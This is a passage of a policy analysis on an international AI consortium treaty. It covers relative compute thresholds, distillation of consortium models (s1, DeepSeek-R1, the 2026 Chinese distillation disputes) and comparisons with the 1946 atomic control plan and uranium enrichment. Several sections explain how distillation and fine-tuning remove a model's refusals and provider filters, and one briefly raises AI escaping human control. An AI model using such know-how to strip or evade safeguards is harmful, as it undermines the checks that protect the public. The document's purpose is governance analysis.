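| Twelve months, in compute | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes, if the consortium publishes its total |
| Ten benchmark points | Ten points lower | Ten points lower | No |

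A benchmark gap also shares the weaknesses of other capability thresholds: examiners need a finished model, and its score depends on the harness.

The American rule suggests a way around part of this problem. Officials would have used benchmarks to choose the reference model and then expressed the limit in operations. A consortium could choose one of its older models as the most capable that outsiders may match, estimate each year how much compute a developer using public methods would need to match it, and publish a limit somewhat below that figure. The limit would fall automatically as methods improved. When the consortium judged a newer model safe to match, it could make that model the reference. During a pause, it would keep the existing reference. The estimate would be uncertain, as N was, but outsiders would know the limit before they started training.

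### How many models a relative threshold covers

The strongest practical argument for relative thresholds is that regulators can plan for them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, projects total AI compute, growing by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and divides it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Besides the figures for 10^25 FLOP given earlier, it predicts a total of 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81, including models from earlier years. For a relative threshold, it counts only the new models each year that come within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The table puts both counts on a yearly basis by subtracting each median total from the next, which is only approximate.

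| New models in | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

The last column hardly changes because the largest training run grows along with the others. An agency that could examine 15 models thoroughly in 2025 could do the same in 2028 with the same staff, but an agency responsible for every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have about five times as many new models.

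The forecast is less certain than the steady medians suggest, since the 90% ranges for the relative threshold run from 6 to 35 models a year. Kumar and Manning found that their method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from those same years. They also left out 2024 because its data were incomplete, and their database misses many smaller models.

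One proposed version would be easy to administer. At the start of each quarter, the regulator notes the largest existing model, and for the next three months the rule covers any new model that uses more than a tenth of that model's compute. The threshold can never fall, because the largest run on record can only grow. A project that starts below the threshold therefore can't end up above it halfway through, as it could if an agency kept lowering a fixed limit.

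### Whether danger is relative

A lead also gives people time to prepare. The bureau argued that if each generation of models spread in stages, people could understand its risks and develop protections before it was widely available. If the consortium's newest model is good at finding software flaws, it can find them and the software's owners can repair them before outsiders are allowed to build anything similar. Under the one-tenth rule with fivefold annual growth, the owners would have 17 months, or ten if methods also improve threefold a year.

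But ten months is not much time to deal with other dangers. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen is just as dangerous even if the consortium has a model ten times larger, unless the larger model has led to a vaccine that people have received. If a system escapes human control, a more capable one in a sealed laboratory may not help. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its distance to the frontier. The case that distance matters is good for hacking but much weaker for pathogens, where a fixed ceiling is safer.

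The American rules were also justified by what foreign buyers could already get, a justification that a consortium would lack. Officials raised the limit on computers, and exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight one, because controlling these products added little safety when alternatives were on sale or free to download. Outside developers couldn't download the consortium's secret models, so even if the consortium had built a model ten times larger than a given one, that would be no evidence that letting others build the smaller one is harmless.

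Even the American comparison depends on open-weight models being safe enough themselves. In January 2025 the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that open-weight models' benefits outweighed their risks "for now". Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that in August 2026 administration officials told AI companies they were considering extending the government's voluntary reviews of new frontier models to open-weight ones, which were then exempt. If a published model turned out to be dangerous, a rule that exempted every weaker closed model would do little additional harm, since anyone could already download the dangerous one. A treaty that let outside developers train anything up to the level of the best published model would be riskier, because a single theft or illegal release of the consortium's weights would raise the limit for everyone.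 The treaty should therefore count only models that their developers were allowed to publish.

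## Distillation and fine-tuning of a consortium's models by outside developers

Outside developers can benefit from a consortium's models without stealing weights. If the consortium sells access to a model, a customer can collect its answers and train another model on them. Customers who can fine-tune the model on the consortium's computers can adapt it to their own purposes. If the consortium publishes the weights, anyone can train them further. These methods all take so little computation that a limit on the size of each training run hardly restricts them.

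### What passes to the new model

In distillation, the existing model is called the teacher and the new one the student. The developer sends the teacher thousands of questions, keeps the useful answers, often with the reasoning written out, and trains the student to predict that text token by token. The student picks up the methods and style in those answers, but it doesn't get the teacher's weights and learns few of the facts that nobody asked about. It may not learn to refuse dangerous requests either, because its developer can leave refusals out of the examples. Any filters the provider runs around the teacher don't carry over to the student. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards.

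A teacher can also improve a student without writing any of its training text. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so it could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Developers can have a teacher write tasks for their own models to practise on, too. A treaty that covered only training on a model's answers would miss both uses.

With hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples and the provider trains a private copy of the model, which the customer uses over the internet. The customer gets the model's full ability, adapted to the job, which is more than distillation gives. But the weights never leave the provider, who can read the examples, test the copy and switch it off. The main danger is that further training can weaken a model's refusals, so the provider has to test every copy again.

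When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who downloads them gets all of the model's abilities, including those nobody has discovered yet. The download doesn't include the developer's external filters, and the new owner can train away the model's refusals. Having the weights also makes distillation more efficient, because the owner can see the probability the teacher model assigns to every possible next token, while a customer usually sees only the chosen token.

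### How little a student needs

A well-known experiment from early 2025 shows how cheap distillation can be. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and an answer to each. They selected 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, that is

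16 × 1,560 s × 0.4 × (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s) ≈ 10^19 FLOP.

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost of the fine-tuning run at a few tens of dollars. The run used a ten-thousandth of the compute that the MIRI draft allows for post-training. Alibaba reported training Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which implies that the base model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, some 350,000 times as much as the fine-tuning.

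DeepSeek used far more examples. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained a large model, R1-Zero, through reinforcement learning, using 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek then developed R1 from this work and fine-tuned several smaller models on R1's reasoning. One of them, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, learned from 800,000 finished examples. If these averaged 5,000 tokens, two passes over them took roughly 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

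Muennighoff and colleagues compare percentage scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME 2024 and MATH500, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before further training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, trained on 1,000 examples | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, with control over how long it reasons | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
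| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, teacher of s1 | 60.0 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Qwen trained on 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, its teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

s1 scored almost as well as its teacher, Gemini, on AIME, but the test has only 30 problems. Qwen solved 8 before the training, s1 solved 17 at its best and Gemini solved 18. The test also closely resembled the training material, because the question pool included AIME problems from earlier years.

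The results for R1's student are more informative because it learned from many more examples and the table gives its teacher's scores on all three tests. One way to measure what a student keeps is the share of the gap it closes:

(student's score − starting score) ÷ (teacher's score − starting score).

With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the starting point, the student closes 86% of the gap on AIME, 77% on MATH500 and 58% on GPQA. These shares are approximate because DeepSeek started from a different version of Qwen. One would expect the lower share on GPQA if methods of reasoning transfer more easily than knowledge, since its science questions depend more on facts and R1 has about twenty times as many parameters to store them.

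The s1 results also support this. An automated grader judged only 53.6% of the training answers correct, yet the student improved a great deal, so it probably learned how to work through long problems more than new facts. *Deep Learning for Physicists* connects s1 with the hypothesis that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that post-training teaches it how to present them. If that is right, a compute limit on outside developers' base models also limits what they can gain from a teacher, though s1's base model was trained with well over the 10^24 FLOP that MAGIC would allow.

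s1 matched much of its teacher's performance, but limited evidence suggests that it did not learn to benefit from longer reasoning in the same way. Muennighoff and colleagues controlled the length by cutting the reasoning off or by inserting "Wait" when the model was about to stop, and accuracy rose with length, as it does for OpenAI's o1. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that most of this pattern came from cutting the reasoning short, which makes the model worse. Models trained with reinforcement learning exceed their earlier best when they reason for longer, but forcing s1 to continue gained only two problems on AIME before the gains levelled off.

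The 2026 evidence fits the test scores but is less precise, because it doesn't come from controlled measurements. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company and government documents. The review found that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller system but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects anti-distillation measures to affect the post-training of intermediate releases, and limits on computing power to affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

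A distilled model may cause trouble for a consortium even if it gains only selected skills. A student model that closed 86% of the gap in finding software flaws would be dangerous even if it knew little else. Distillation may also be the best way for a small developer to get such a skill. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's small models did better when trained on R1's reasoning than when trained with the same reinforcement learning as R1.

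### The disputes of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic based the attribution on account and request records, and in some cases on evidence from other companies that had seen the same activity. The requests focused on reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. Also in February, OpenAI warned US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to replicate its models (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*).

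Eadicicco reports on a White House memo of 23 April that made the accusation official. The administration planned to share information with American companies and look for ways to hold foreign developers accountable. The Chinese embassy replied that China's progress came from its own effort and international cooperation.

In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and White House officials said it had copied the abilities of Anthropic's most powerful model. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure over China’s AI surge amid ‘distillation’ accusations* reports that the government was also considering a ban or limits on foreign open-weight models. A group of 179 American startups objected that such restrictions would deny them cheap models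 and protect the largest companies. Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Perplexity asked for "a legal and commercial framework" instead.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and promised countermeasures if the United States suppressed Chinese companies on this pretext, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private talks in July, when they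 said they were open to acting on intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to the Reuters report.

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that by mid-October the United States had not put any of the companies on its Entity List over distillation. Being listed would have restricted their purchases of American technology. The strongest measure since then, a rule that took effect on 19 November, restricts Chinese companies' use of large amounts of computing power in overseas data centres. The rule reduces what they can do with the answers they have already collected but doesn't stop them from collecting more.

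The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic's count had meanwhile reached nearly 200 million exchanges. If each exchange averages 1,000 tokens, that is 2 × 10^11 tokens, about 1% of the text on which Alibaba trained Qwen2.5. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on all of it once would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, still within the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. So even copying on this scale is large for post-training but small for pre-training, which again agrees with Chan.

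Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also challenged DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained through distillation. How much this omission matters depends on how that cost is counted. At an assumed $50 per million tokens, five billion tokens would add $250,000, less than 5 percent of the reported total. Including a share of what American companies spent on developing the teacher models could make the total many times higher. Treaty drafters face the same choice when they decide how to count a teacher model's compute.

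None of these counts measures how much any model gained. The best public sign that the copying mattered comes from a person familiar with Z.AI, who told Reuters that American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against copying had helped delay GLM-5.5, Z.AI's next flagship model. This is one anonymous source, and flagship models are often late for other reasons.

### Modified models under EU, California and New York rules

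Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties for the modification if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, over 200,000 times the compute of the s1 run. The rule protects hobbyists and hospitals well, but it would be a poor way to decide which work to reserve for the consortium. More capable models usually took more compute to train, so the rule would allow the most further training on the models that most need watching. It also compares the new training only with the model being modified, which for s1 was Qwen, so it ignores how powerful the Gemini teacher was.

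California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the transparency of frontier developers, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model, so a company can't avoid the law by dividing the work into stages. For example, if a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25, the model is covered.

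The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act explicitly mentioned distillation. According to a client alert on JD Supra, it would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student had similar capabilities and its compute cost more than $5 million. At two dollars per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. s1 used several hundred thousand times less compute than that, so the act would not have covered it. Lawyers could also have disputed whether a student that matches its teacher in mathematics but not in science has "similar capabilities".

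MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final text drops the clause under which a model could count as a frontier model because it was distilled. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same compute threshold as California's law and counts later training the same way. Like any other model, a distilled model is still covered if it is trained with more than 10^26 operations.

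On the most natural reading of the New York law, someone who downloads another company's very large model and fine-tunes it with 10^19 operations is not a frontier developer. The total for the model includes the original run, but the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model.

These are reasonable choices for laws about publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, where leaving out a distilled model means the public learns less about it. Under a treaty on exclusive development, the same omission would let an outside developer have some of the ability that the treaty was supposed to reserve.

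### Counting the teacher's compute

Aguirre's proposal adds the teacher's training compute to the student's total, so a student can be reserved for the consortium while anyone may still use its stronger teacher. Suppose the limit for outside developers is 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Qwen2.5-32B took about 3.5 × 10^24 and R1 about 4 × 10^24, so both are permitted. When someone trains Qwen on R1's answers, the total comes to about 7.5 × 10^24 and the student is reserved, although it is weaker than R1.

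A better rule would take the largest total among the contributing models and add only the new training. The student in the example would then count as slightly more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP and stay legal, while any student of a reserved model would be reserved. But a developer could combine the strengths of many permitted teachers without raising the total much. That seems acceptable if regulators also test the strongest outside models.

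Counting only the computation that the teacher used to write the examples wouldn't work, because the student's total would then hardly reflect its teacher. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so writing the assumed four billion tokens of examples took roughly 3 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of R1's training compute.

When the teacher is an outside company's model, counting its training compute toward the student's total requires someone to know that figure. Google hasn't published it for the Gemini model used to train s1, so the university researchers couldn't have worked out their own total. The regulator would have to publish at least a rounded figure for every model on sale. When the teacher is a consortium model above the limit, no figure is needed, because every student is above the limit too. Counting the teacher's compute then has the same effect as reserving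 every model derived from a reserved one.

### Reserving every derived model

A ban on derived models would affect many people who have no interest in frontier AI. Suppose an insurance company has a consortium model sort 1,000 customer letters into ten categories, then trains a small program on the results so that it can sort the rest cheaply. That program would be a derived model. Exempting models trained on small amounts of text wouldn't solve this, because the exemption would also cover reasoning models like s1, which was fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. The treaty would do better to exempt derived models based on what they can produce. A program that can only choose one of ten labels can't carry over much general reasoning, regardless of which model it was trained on.

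The ban would also have to stop at some point in a chain of models trained on one another's output. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a better version on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. The American agencies allege that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on the output of American models. If that is true, and if those models had been reserved, the university researchers would have broken the ban because of something DeepSeek did in secret. Developers also train on text from the internet, and much of that text will come from the consortium's models once people use them widely. A fair rule would apply only to developers who knew, or should have known, that they were training on a reserved model's output.

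Proving that a company distilled a model is the harder problem. A provider can tell from its records that the company collected answers, but not whether it trained on them or how much it gained. Anthropic and Moonshot could both be right about Kimi K3's origins, since a company can collect millions of answers and also improve its model's architecture. Testing the finished model doesn't prove distillation either, because two developers can reach the same ability independently, and a model that calls itself Claude may have learned to do so from public web pages.

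To find out, inspectors need the training data. They could examine it for large runs, and the MIRI draft would require this for any run above 10^22 FLOP. They couldn't do so for a run as small as s1's, because even the MIRI draft lets anyone operate 16 chips without supervision.

The treaty could shift part of the burden of proof to developers. If an independent body found that a developer had collected a large number of answers from the consortium's models in breach of the terms, the developer would have to open its training records. If it refused, its next model would count as derived from the consortium's. This would work against companies with millions of exchanges and a product to sell, but would do little against a small group that collected a few thousand answers and kept the student model to itself. The body, like a licensing regulator, should be separate from the consortium.

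The consortium might also add a faint statistical pattern to its models' answers and test whether a model suspected of being trained on them reproduces it. A match would be stronger evidence of distillation than similar ability would be. But rewording the answers before training would weaken the pattern, so its absence would be little evidence against distillation.

### Restricting answers and access

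The consortium can make copying harder by hiding its models' written reasoning, checking who its customers are, limiting how much each may use and watching for unusual patterns of use. The main advantage of these measures is that they don't require examining another company's models or proving what happened inside that company. The delay at Z.AI suggests that they can have some effect.

Measures against distillation also affect customers who aren't copying anything. According to Zhou, Anthropic responded to distillation by restricting changes to a conversation's history, which developers of ordinary products may want to make, for instance to shorten a long conversation. Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for a doctor or an engineer to check an answer. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the American agencies recommend that providers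 subtly alter their answers when they suspect malicious distillation.

Even an accurate detector would mostly flag innocent customers. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million accounts belong to copiers, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 900 copiers and about 10,000 ordinary customers, so about eleven out of twelve flagged accounts would be innocent. A hospital that sends thousands of similar requests about X-rays could be among them. If the consortium secretly gave the hospital worse answers, patients could suffer. The consortium should therefore block suspected accounts openly and let customers appeal, though this also tells copiers that they have been caught.

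Limits on volume do little to stop someone who wants to copy one skill. Sending all 59,029 questions in the original s1 collection would be ordinary use for a medium-sized company. Customers can also pass on the answers they receive. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, treats buying other people's conversations as harder to stop than direct copying.

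Hosted fine-tuning would remove one legitimate reason for distilling. A hospital that wants a model for its own records could have the consortium adapt one, and the consortium would see the training examples and keep the weights. But the hospital would have to hand over patient records and depend on the consortium's prices and continued approval. Some customers would need a model that runs on their own computers, and the consortium could distil small, specialised models for them itself and test each one before release.

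The consortium could provide results from its most capable models instead of letting people chat with those models. A list of candidate drugs or software repairs reveals much less of a model's general ability than an open-ended chat that includes its reasoning. Ordinary users would lose a great deal, because they couldn't ask the best models their own questions.

### Releasing only models that are safe to copy

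The consortium could also assume that outsiders will copy whatever it makes available. Before offering a model to the public, it would ask whether the world would be safe if others acquired the model's abilities without its safeguards. If not, it would keep the model for internal use. This approach doesn't require proof of copying, so it also works against small groups that inspectors would never find.

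Examiners can partly test this in advance by distilling the new model into the best open-weight models, removing the refusals and seeing what the resulting models can do in areas such as hacking or pathogen design. On the assumptions above, repeating DeepSeek's distillation into Qwen would take 1,000 H100s about an hour, so examiners could do this several times for every release. Like other capability tests, it would show only the minimum that outsiders could achieve.

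The test result would also go out of date. Muennighoff and colleagues improved s1 significantly by using a different teacher for the same 1,000 questions, and a better base model could make just as much difference. The consortium would have to repeat the test whenever a stronger open-weight model appeared. If the consortium only sells access, it can withdraw a model that no longer passes, but it can't recall answers people have already saved. Released weights can't be withdrawn, so they need the wider safety margin suggested earlier.

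The drawback is that ordinary users would get a weaker model, perhaps a year or more behind the consortium's best, even though nearly all of them would have used the better one harmlessly. Member governments would probably object to paying for abilities that their hospitals and companies can't use. But the delay would most affect models with dangerous skills, whereas a ban on derived models would also cover an insurance company's letter-sorting program.

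The consortium's own pace also matters. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil from. Similarly, if the consortium serves its models to the public, slowing its own progress would slow the outside developers who distil from them. If it keeps its best models internal, it can advance without giving outsiders a better model to distil from, but then it has to protect those models' answers as carefully as their weights, because a file of 1,000 good examples is far smaller than the weights of a large model and much easier to smuggle out.

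## Atomic energy: the dangerous activities of 1946 and uranium enrichment levels

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 proposal by American officials and scientists, called for an authority that would produce all the world's bomb material and lease some of it out for peaceful use after making it unfit for weapons. An AI consortium that kept its strongest models to itself and released only weaker ones would resemble that authority. The report is named after Dean Acheson, the State Department official whose committee commissioned the plan, and David Lilienthal, who led the consultants who devised it. The consultants included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory.

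The consultants considered giving the authority all atomic work and decided against it. They expected a complete monopoly to disrupt industry and irritate so many people that the security measures would lose support. They also wanted competent experts outside the authority, partly to keep it from becoming inbred. So they needed a line between "dangerous" work, reserved for the authority, and "safe" work, left to countries and their citizens.

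### What the authority would have reserved

Making a bomb involves three problems: obtaining raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning it into a weapon. (Uranium-235 is the isotope, or variety, of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.) The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of these problems, or could do so after subtle alterations. A uranium mine was therefore dangerous, although its owner would still need factories and a weapons laboratory to build a bomb.

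| Reserved for the authority | Open to countries and companies |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Radioactive tracers in science, medicine and industry |
| Enriching uranium | Small research reactors with denatured fuel |
| Reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Power reactors with denatured fuel, under some supervision |
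| Research on atomic explosives | All other research |

Denatured fuel is material mixed with another isotope to make it unsuitable for bombs. For reactors, the consultants considered both the quality and the amount of material. They judged an installation safe if its material was denatured and there was too little of it for a bomb, provided the installation didn't produce much new material. If only one of these conditions held, the installation might still be safe with supervision. Large amounts of undenatured material were always dangerous.

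The open work depended on the reserved work because only the authority could make the fuel. Making the fuel would also generate about one kilowatt of power for every kilowatt from the open reactors, so the consultants expected roughly half of all atomic power to remain an international monopoly.

The consultants wanted the authority to have an exclusive right mainly because they distrusted inspection. If a country may run its own plutonium reactor for electricity, an inspector has to work out what the country intends to do with the plutonium, which doesn't matter if only the authority may run such reactors. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls the opening of a mine by anyone else a "red light" in itself. Scher and colleagues similarly presume that anyone who exceeds the training limit they propose is trying to build superintelligence. The consultants also wanted the authority to do its own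 research, because they thought a mere police force would soon know too little to recognise new dangers.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager revive part of this argument in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024). They think an international monopoly on AI would need less invasive monitoring than verifying limits on everyone, though it might erode national sovereignty. The monitoring would be less invasive only if the reserved activity looks different from what outsiders may lawfully do. In 1946 hardly anyone had an innocent reason to build a plutonium reactor in secret. But a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that serves customers, so its existence is evidence of a violation only if the treaty reserves large data centres as well as large training runs.

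### Denatured material

Isotopes of the same element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a country that wanted to remove the denaturing isotope would need a separation plant of the kind the United States built at Oak Ridge during the war, though smaller. The denatured material would still work in a reactor. TIME called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report. Leneice Wu's study for the US Congress, *The Baruch Plan* (1972), also finds that the open category relied mainly on it.

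On 9 April 1946, twelve days after publishing the report, the State Department (1946) released a statement that raised doubts about denaturing. It was written by twelve specialists from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer. They estimated that a country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but only some months if it already had a plant. They thought it unwise to count on even a year's delay without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed. They also said that some denatured materials would still explode, though with much less force. Denatured fuel was therefore safe only as long as nobody outside the authority could enrich uranium, so the whole line depended on controlling enrichment.

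Denaturing has since worked for uranium. The low-enriched fuel in most power reactors is in effect uranium-235 denatured with uranium-238. But denaturing failed for plutonium, as the United States showed in 1962 by exploding a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a large share of the isotopes that were supposed to make it unusable in weapons. Leneice Wu wrote in 1972 that nobody had yet demonstrated denaturing in practice, which was right about plutonium but probably too harsh about uranium.

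Training an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests resembles denaturing, but the protection is much weaker. The model's new owner can remove it with a little fine-tuning, whereas reversing denaturing requires a factory. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did, is closer to denaturing, because someone who wants the missing ability has to find the data and train the model on it. But this may still take only a tiny share of the original computation, and anyone with a few chips can try it unobserved.

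### A line that was meant to move

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants expected a constant stream of discoveries but denied that these would make safeguards impossible. They wrote that the line between safe and dangerous activities "will not stay fixed", and thought it might move in either direction. For example, a better way of using denatured material in bombs would make some open reactors dangerous, while a safer reactor design might allow the authority to give up some of its monopoly. They thought an agency that couldn't re-examine the line didn't deserve confidence.

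The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that the authority's charter define the clearly dangerous and clearly safe activities, and acknowledged that the cases in between would be among the hardest parts to write. It left open which changes would need the approval of individual countries, which would need only that of a body such as the UN Security Council, and which the authority could make by itself. The AI proposals also differ on who must approve changes. Scher and colleagues give each council member a veto, while Forethought's draft would let the United States change the limit alone.

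The consultants also asked how the authority could regain control of an activity it had wrongly classed as safe. For a power reactor, this is difficult but possible, because the authority can stop supplying fuel and inspectors can see whether the reactor is running. An AI agency that reclassified an open-weight model could not cut off its users in this way, because they would already have the weights.

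Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American proposal in June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the division almost intact. The authority would own or manage all dangerous activities, have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, and license other activities, including research reactors, tracers and, "to some extent", power production. Baruch agreed that the line wasn't "hard and fast" and wanted a way to revise it. He was less definite about mines, where the form of control would depend on the deposit. He also thought the public had overestimated denaturing.

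Baruch argued that the international authority should have a monopoly on weapons research because only the best-informed agency could tell where dangerous work began. This is a good reason to give the authority a say in where to draw the line, but his plan would also have let it decide how far its own monopoly extended. The consultants wanted as much work as possible to stay in national and private hands, but neither they nor Baruch provided for a separate body to enforce this. An AI consortium that drew its own line would have the same conflict of interest, with more money at stake.

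Baruch's larger changes concerned punishment. He wanted to prevent any country from using its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the talks ended in November 1949, shortly after the first Soviet nuclear test. So nobody ever had to apply the 1946 line to a doubtful case.

### Enrichment levels

Countries built their own reactors and enrichment plants. Since 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has promoted peaceful atomic energy and checked that countries don't divert material to weapons. Its inspectors examine what the dangerous plants produce, whereas the authority proposed in 1946 would have owned the plants. For uranium, the inspectors look largely at the enrichment level, which is the percentage of uranium-235.

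Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3% to 5%. Uranium enriched to less than 20% counts as low-enriched, and anything at 20% or above counts as highly enriched. Weapons-grade uranium is near 90%. The 20% boundary is a convention, but the mass needed to sustain a chain reaction rises steeply as enrichment falls. A bare sphere of weapons-grade uranium can sustain one at about 50 kg, whereas a sphere enriched to 20% would have to weigh several hundred kilograms, far too much for a practical bomb.

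These percentages make 20% look like an early stage on the way to 90%. To see why it isn't, one has to count the effort, which engineers measure in separative work. They assign each enrichment level x, written as a fraction, the value

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

An enrichment plant takes in an amount F of feed and turns it into an amount P of product and an amount W of waste. The separative work is the total value that comes out minus the value that went in:

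S = P × V(x_P) + W × V(x_W) − F × V(x_F).

Suppose the feed is natural uranium at 0.711% and the waste still contains 0.3%. Since no uranium-235 disappears, making 1 kg at 90% takes

F = (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 218.25 kg

of feed and leaves 217.25 kg of waste. The values are V(0.9) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, so

S ≈ 1.758 + 217.25 × 5.771 − 218.25 × 4.869 ≈ 193 units.

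The same calculation gives 38.3 units for each kilogram at 20%. Making 1 kg at 90% requires 4.55 kg at 20%, which takes 4.55 × 38.3 ≈ 174 units to produce. So 90% of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 20%.

This is because enrichment mostly consists of removing uranium-238, and nearly all of it comes out early. By the time the uranium reaches 20% enrichment, the plant has reduced 218 kg to less than 5 kg, and only 3.55 kg of waste is left to remove. Different assumptions about the waste hardly change the result.

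The last column of the table shows how long a plant that performs 5,000 units a year would take to get from each level to 25 kg of uranium-235 in 90% enriched uranium. These times don't include building the bomb.

| Level | Material needed for 1 kg at 90% | Share of the work done | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | None | 13 months |
| 3.67% | 27 kg | 64% | 20 weeks |
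| 20% | 4.6 kg | 90% | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 98% | 9 days |

The IAEA calls the 25 kg a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. For low-enriched uranium, the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, because the owner would still have to enrich it further. For plutonium, it is 8 kg.

### The limits in the 2015 Iran deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for fifteen years. During that time it would keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (about 203 kg of uranium), the gas that centrifuges process, or the equivalent in other forms. The deal also limited Iran to about 5,000 working first-generation centrifuges, which together perform at most about 5,000 units a year, the figure assumed above.

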